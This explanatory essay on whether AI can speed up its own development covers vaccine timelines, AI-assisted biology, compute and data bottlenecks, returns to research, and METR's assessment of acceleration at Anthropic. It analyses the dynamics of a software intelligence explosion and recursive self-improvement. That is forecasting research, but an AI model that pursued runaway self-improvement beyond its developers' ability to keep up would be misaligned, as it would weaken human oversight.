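A better thinker could also have shortened the later stages. In the large trial, participants had two injections 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from 14 days after the second. Researchers then had to wait until enough participants caught the virus, and the final analysis used 196 cases. Ten times as many participants would have produced those cases in roughly a tenth of the waiting time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of parallel testing, but it wouldn't have shortened the 42 days before infections were counted.

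The FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their second injection, which puts the minimum at about 88 days. The rule was meant to catch side effects that might take weeks to appear, so abolishing it would not have shown any sooner whether they occurred.

Suppose thinking and review had taken no time, the small trials had lasted eight weeks and the large one 88 days, and the batch and its checks had taken as long as they actually did. The whole process would then have taken about 210 days, making it 1.6 times as fast. This is a rough estimate, and a determined developer could finish sooner. Researchers could have measured protection within weeks by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but such a small study cannot reveal rare side effects, and it raises ethical objections. Companies did use another method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list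 by manufacturing doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

The design that Moderna chose in January worked, so someone who had known this in advance could have skipped the trials. But the German company CureVac used the same general technology, a strand of genetic material that cells use to make a viral protein, and its first vaccine was only about 48% effective. Existing data may have contained clues to the difference, but the specialists on both teams couldn't settle the matter without trials. This case doesn't settle how much a superhuman biologist could have predicted, which is the main point on which Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

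A fast-spreading virus is also a favourable case, because people catch it quickly enough for a trial to measure protection within months. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of the drug company Novo Nordisk and other scientists spent more than three decades turning the biology of the hormone GLP-1 into Ozempic, according to R&D World. They spent some of that time designing a molecule that would last in the body, since the natural hormone breaks down within minutes, and better thinking might have saved years of that work.

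AI has begun to speed up that sort of work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 22% and 35% of Claude's designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about 29 to 45 designs to get ten working binders, instead of 67 to 100. Anthropic reported the results itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The results are direct evidence that better choices can reduce the number of experiments, though a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a safe drug.

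### The enzyme system and the data behind it

Moderna's two-day design also depended on slow laboratory work that other people had already done. Researchers had spent years learning how to hold the spike protein of related coronaviruses in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) raised this issue in September. The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, which resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

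Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases from public databases in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed the repeats in raw DNA data, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The search used about 210 million tokens, or roughly a thousand for each enzyme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the same work would have taken an expert weeks or months, and that human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

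Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. According to his account in The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic said its agents had found for themselves. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them.

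Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Outsiders can't easily check either account. If Anthropic is right, the agents took 21 hours to find features that specialists had also found, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that old data can hold answers nobody has noticed. If the drafts did influence the model, the 21 hours leave out much of the work. Either way, comparing 21 hours with four years is misleading, because the four years cover the group's whole study of the enzymes and not just the search for the repeats.

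By both accounts, the discovery relied on viruses people had collected and sequenced, and on an experiment people had run in 2022. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* describes current AI as especially good at finding answers within a box that scientists define, and this search fits that description. The data were not enough to determine what ART does. Anthropic said ART's function was still unknown, and finding out will take more experiments.

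### Shared limits and the size of the lead

Best possible scores and chaos limit what anyone can achieve. So does the amount of computation a problem requires, although faster computers and better methods move that limit. Having to gather observations usually affects only how soon an answer arrives, but if the evidence no longer exists, as with the contents of a burnt book that nobody copied, the answer can't be recovered.

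These limits apply to people too, so a limit on an AI system does not necessarily limit its lead over them. If a person can predict the path of Heninger's pinball for three bounces and a machine can predict it for eleven, chaos prevents the machine from doing much better, but the machine is still eight bounces ahead. The gap closes only where people can reach the limit too, as in noughts and crosses.

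Waiting for experiments removes most of the advantage of faster thinking but almost none of the advantage of better judgement. Suppose a person needs ten experiments, run one after another, to solve a research problem. Each requires ten days of thinking and 30 days of waiting, so the project takes 400 days. A system that thinks 26 times faster but makes the same choices finishes in about 304 days, only 1.3 times as fast. A system that also chooses well enough to need just two experiments finishes in about 61 days, more than six times as fast as the person.

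People have one advantage here because they run the laboratories. Until machines can do the physical work, an AI system that needs a measurement has to persuade or pay someone to make it, or use an experiment someone has already done. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei did not rule out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, with safeguards.

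## Training time, experiments and data as limits on improvement

A long training run delays the next model, but the current model keeps working at the same speed. The developer can improve it in the meantime with better tools, better instructions or a short round of extra training. Forethought cites an analysis in which single such improvements often raised a model's performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

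Training time, computing power for experiments, and data all limit how soon a much better model can arrive. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development without extra chips has to explain how it would overcome all three limits.

### Shorter training runs

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson put the training time of a leading model at about three months. At that pace, a developer training one model at a time could produce at most four generations a year, even if AI did all the other work instantly.

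Davidson replies that training runs need not stay that long. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally able model with less computation, and the developer can use that gain to finish sooner, train a better model, or do some of both. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient and the last run took 100 days. The developer could train an equally good model in 25 days, or train for 100 days and get four times as much effective training. In a 50-day run, it would use half the computation four times as efficiently, so the new model would get twice the effective training of the old one.

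This works only if the training run can be shortened. Each update to a model's parameters builds on the previous one, so some steps have to happen in order. Reinforcement learning adds another minimum to training time, because when a model practises on tasks that last a day, each result takes a day to arrive.

In the simpler of Davidson's two estimates of the remaining delay, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough, retraining means two are needed, so the delay is proportionally largest in forecasts of the fastest acceleration.

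The other estimate comes from a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times faster than in 2025. Half the computing power goes to research and half to training. The table gives the number of months until the modelled ability becomes infinite. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but the columns still show the relative delay.

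| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long here, compared with 1.2 times in the simpler estimate. The results differ because in the simpler estimate, developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts with very fast research and a run that is still long. A developer that expected automation could shorten its runs early, but one that automated its research suddenly would face the longer delay.

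Even the spreadsheet may be too optimistic, because it assumes the developer keeps training the existing model. If a new design could not reuse the old model's weights, the developer would have to train from scratch. Davidson concluded that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating, but that a complete software intelligence explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless the developer's training runs had already shrunk to a month or less, or large gains were possible without retraining.

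### A ceiling on what extra researchers can do

A developer with a million automated researchers still needs computing power to test their ideas. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so later improvements may need more experiments.

Economists describe such situations with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a L^r + (1 − a) K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is computing power for experiments. Y, L and K all equal 1 today. The weight of labour is a, and a higher r means that labour and computing power can replace each other more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − r).

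Suppose computing power stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero. When r is −1, for instance, L^r is simply 1/L. The labour term disappears and leaves

highest possible pace = (1 − a)^(1/r)

With a = 0.5 and r = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or twice today's pace, no matter how many researchers the developer adds. With r = −0.2, it rises to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

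| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, reports that economists' estimates of r for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. Epoch AI had used a value of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon end.

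Davidson set *a* at 0.5 throughout and treated it as less important than *r*, but the ceiling depends heavily on it. If companies spend efficiently, *a* should be close to labour's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With *r* at −0.2, lowering *a* from 0.5 to one third reduces the ceiling from 32 to about 8.

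### Objections to the ceiling

Davidson thinks economists' estimates overstate how tightly computing power limits improvement. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two. Forecasts about automated research depend on the same formula holding when labour grows a thousandfold or more, and nobody has tested it over that range.

Factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it is plausible that better researchers would speed up progress, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

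Economists find values of r closer to zero over longer periods. One explanation is that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson argues that fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of decades. They might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early or work on the software around a model, and only one such approach would have to succeed. But discovering which way of working is best may itself take experiments.

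He then argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given what an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do, and that even a ceiling below 30 seems doubtful. From this he infers that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The reasoning is partly circular, because the formula was meant to estimate how fast progress could become, and he uses a judgement about that speed to choose r. The judgement may still be good, but it lacks support from the economic data.

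Within Davidson's preferred range for r, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 10 to 32 times faster. The ceiling matters much more at 100,000 times the labour, where the pace would be 20 times today's if r is −0.2 and 316 times if r is 0. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite the limits on experiments.

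His best objection is that researchers need experiments, and computing power matters only because experiments require it. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. K would then grow along with L, and the ceiling would rise.

Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. If the best models always use most of a developer's chips, more efficient algorithms make these experiments better but don't let the developer run more of them. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving even as the number of possible experiments near that size fell. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments could be run.

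OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 also supports him. According to Forethought, the company predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. This shows that developers can use small runs to predict how a chosen design will behave at a larger scale. Choosing between designs this way is harder, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

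### Evidence from four AI companies

The available data mean different things depending on whether experiments have to be large. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity for AI research itself, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. An elasticity of 2 means that when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use 2% more computing power per employee.

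Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways:

- **Total computing power as the input.** The elasticity came out at 2.58, which makes r positive. Labour could then replace computing power so easily that no ceiling would exist.
- **Near-frontier experiments as the input.** Whitfill and Wu counted how many training runs of the largest size a company's research computing could pay for. The elasticity came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

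The same history supports both answers because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it were replacing labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if researchers were of little use without them.

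The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it equalled a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were off by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

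The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results as similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling. With a at 0.5, that ceiling would be over 300 times the current pace, too high to matter until labour had grown enormously.

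It should be possible to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Learning without human examples

An automated research team also needs data to train its next model. Language models learned most of what they know from people, and a system that surpasses its developers will eventually have nothing left to learn from them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating.

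Forethought is least concerned about the amount of data. Better software needs less computation and less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse data across many experiments. Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out poor text, and they pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. But once a system is better than the experts, there are no better demonstrations to collect. The system would have to produce them itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each example or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Both methods use computing power that could have gone to experiments.

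A lack of training data could also make it harder for AI systems to build on new ideas. Current models can work with the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because their training data includes millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be no such literature. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so a few papers by the inventor would not teach the next model much. A system that equalled human researchers on inherited methods might therefore fall behind them on methods it had invented. Forethought calls this problem the "paradigm tax", and expects developers to deal with it by generating many examples or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer.

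Forethought would be surprised if these problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that slowing every step by the same proportion doesn't prevent acceleration. If successive improvements would have taken 100, 80 and 64 days, and data problems make each one 50% longer, they take 150, 120 and 96 days, and each is still a fifth shorter than the one before.

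The argument is correct for a constant handicap, but the handicap might grow. If data problems made each step 30% harder than the last, while the underlying trend still cut the time per step by 20%, each step would take 4% longer than the one before (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Forethought expects the extra difficulty to arrive mostly once, when systems pass the level of the best experts. It points out that data in many fields have already been approaching that level, possibly without any slowdown. This supports its case but is weak evidence about what happens well above that level.

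Some of the information a developer needs comes only from real use. A test can show at once whether a program runs, but people may have to work with it for months before they know whether it is easy to maintain. If the developer rewards only the test result, its models may keep scoring higher on tests without doing better work.

For AI research, Forethought can answer that the developer is also the user, so the developer can watch its own systems do research, see where they go wrong, and build training tasks to correct the faults. For other work, Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. The AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers might develop a very efficient learning method inside a data centre and then apply it to jobs they had never seen. If a thousand people recorded their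 work for four months, the system would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

This answer is convincing where the quality of work soon becomes clear. It is weaker where the outcome takes years, since four months of recordings can't show how a five-year project ended, however many people take part. Even in AI research, some feedback is slow, because a developer may not learn whether a design works at the largest scale until it has trained a model of that size. Forethought acknowledges that companies may also refuse to share records of how they work, but it expects competition to reduce their resistance.

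Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI might improve rapidly at mathematics, at making algorithms more efficient and at other work that a computer can check, while the abilities that matter to most employers improve much more slowly. The developer would then have a system that is far ahead of its staff on some tasks but still depends on them for others.

### When improvement sustains itself

If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, better software lets the chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

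Forethought illustrates this with a developer that starts with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

| Efficiency doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (fading) | Months | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months |
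|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress accelerates in the right-hand columns because the work needed grows more slowly than the workforce. That pattern would have to break down at some point, because otherwise efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

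The general condition is that each doubling of all the research effort so far must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency. Economists call the number of doublings the return to research. If the return is q, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/q) / 2

times as long as the last. At a return of 1, every doubling takes the same time. At 3, each takes 63% as long as the one before, and at 0.7 each takes 35% longer.

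Forethought reports that Epoch AI used past data to estimate this return at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for new abilities and for improvements that multiply one another, Forethought put the current return for AI software at about 1 to 4. Because researchers achieved those gains while their computing power was growing, it lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer with a fixed number of chips. In that range, the loop might or might not sustain itself.

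In its 2026 essay on data, Forethought says some new algorithms help only when a model is large, so part of past progress may have come from developers repeatedly reaching scales that nobody had tried. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast had training computation stayed constant, the return would also be half as high. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

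A feedback loop that isn't self-sustaining can still produce rapid change. With a return of 0.7, if software efficiency first doubles in 30 days, the next four doublings take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in 300 days, even though progress slowed throughout. A developer's staff might find that period as hard to keep up with as the start of an intelligence explosion.

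### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one rating. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × response of the index to better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They estimated that algorithms and research inputs both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the last quantity they used 6.5, which means doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would then have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimated that each point makes it about 9% more productive, based on the speed-ups AI engineers had reported since coding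 agents appeared.

A doubling of efficiency currently seems to make research about one and a half times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself. The loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

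The result depends heavily on quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the requirement would fall to 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. Another estimate, that algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, would raise the requirement to 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

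Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate is that it falls short by a factor of only about 1.7. The smaller shortfall could disappear within a few model generations if AI became more useful to researchers, but closing Naam's would take a much larger change.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training but not the rest. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to almost nothing, total efficiency roughly doubles, then stays there until somebody improves the other. Amdahl's law thus applies to the software that AI is improving as well as to the people and machines that improve it.

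### More tasks and cheaper work

A return to research above 1 may not be enough if AI can do only part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

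Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and distinguishes AI's capability, the share of tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

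He measured capability with METR's time horizons and assumed that AI takes over research tasks in order of length, shortest first. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half of all the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and a second would cut it to 8%. The horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, but he attributed only 46% of that growth to better software, so a doubling would take about 285 days if computing power stopped growing.

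He then compared both kinds of progress with the growth of research staff, on a scale where acceleration requires a value above 1. He estimated 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the doubling needed for acceleration. Both estimates have wide ranges, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

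When Tadepalli drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust, since efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

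The capability score is probably the less reliable of the two, because research tasks can be hard for AI for reasons other than length. A person may need only ten minutes to choose a research goal, yet Anthropic considers its models weak at this. If such choices are hard to automate, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the time horizons suggest.

Tadepalli also leaves out the limits that sceptics usually raise first. His model covers the computing power needed to run automated researchers, but not what they need for experiments or for training their successors. If experiments have to be large, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the loop could stall even if both of his conditions held.

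All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, or nearly so, to isolate the effect of software. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, and revenue from better models pays for more chips. Progress could therefore accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. That acceleration would depend on chip factories and power stations, so it would give developers more warning than one driven by software alone.

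## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

Modelling the feedback loop requires an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer one from public test scores and company announcements. On 5 November, the testing organisation METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff involved in the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

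### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the information it could see. This included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power Anthropic used for training, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members, but the interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data altogether.

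In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The 1.9-fold estimate

In the main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty was wider than that interval, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

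The confidence interval covers uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimated acceleration to 1.4-fold. METR offered two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the change. For example, if the index seemed to rise by 10 points a year at first and by 19 later, but the true earlier rate was 13.6, the acceleration was 1.4-fold rather than 1.9-fold, even though recent progress was just as fast. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its scores may be the better guide. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors.

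The newest scores came from three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The scores of public models alone could be explained by one jump in ability with Claude Mythos and progress at the old rate otherwise. A single jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 would also produce 19 points in a year, but later models would then improve at the old rate. The unreleased models kept gaining quickly, which makes that explanation harder to defend. Adding them also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

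The comparison assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024, but no direct check of this exists. The comparison also covers only the kinds of work in the tests. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR acknowledged that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work might have sped up much less.

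METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and mentions evidence that the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### AI's share of the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change of pace. Anthropic kept adding computing power, which presumably helped its models improve, but it did so at a steady rate, so this can't explain the change.

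METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, AI added 80% of the old pace, and without it Anthropic would have been working at 1.2 times that pace. If the pace rose only 1.3-fold, the same share would mean AI added 24% of the old pace. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

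The argument that AI caused the acceleration relies partly on ruling out other causes. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and depend on computing power, so some other input would have had to grow enormously to produce one. The work done by AI agents did grow enormously, and staff told METR in interviews that it helped them a great deal. This makes 80% a reasonable guess, but an experiment that took AI tools away from some research teams would provide much stronger evidence.

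METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the following 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. However, its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment. Even without such a bottleneck, Anthropic's models could keep improving at the present pace without speeding up again.

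One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies that researchers can easily substitute for computing power, and the other implies that they can't substitute for it at all. Anthropic's records of its experiments might help settle the question. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so economists can't use it to choose between the two estimates.

### What the redactions hide

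METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can compare the published index scores with other benchmarks, but they can't test the unreleased models or tell why METR chose 80% instead of 50%.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what drives the speed-up were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.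 He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The second reason is serious, since a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for others. But it is an argument against publication, not against showing the evidence to a few people who would keep it secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, made this point after Anthropic declined to give him the full report, and on 4 December he asked for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026).

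Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is an earlier case in which the published summary left out a lot. Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

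"Not yet twice as fast" is literally true of a 1.97-fold speedup, but most readers would probably imagine a smaller one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference matters because Anthropic has tied a commitment to the number two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

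1. It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in that week's filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. Her view is plausible but unconfirmed, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two, and its baseline may not be the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. METR listed reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

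Anthropic's own tests were also inconclusive. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements. Two weeks after Anthropic's assessment, METR published results for public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

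### More activity than results

Anthropic staff described a much larger change than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains do not equal company-wide gains.

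Counts of code show a similar pattern. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many code submissions, which are sets of proposed changes to a project. Submissions may still need corrections or be rejected.

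Fewer studies measure the results of this work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap between activity and output is even larger in the OpenAI figures that Naam examined, where each experiment took nearly 78 times as many tokens as before.

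| Where | Growth in activity | Growth in results |
|---|---|---|
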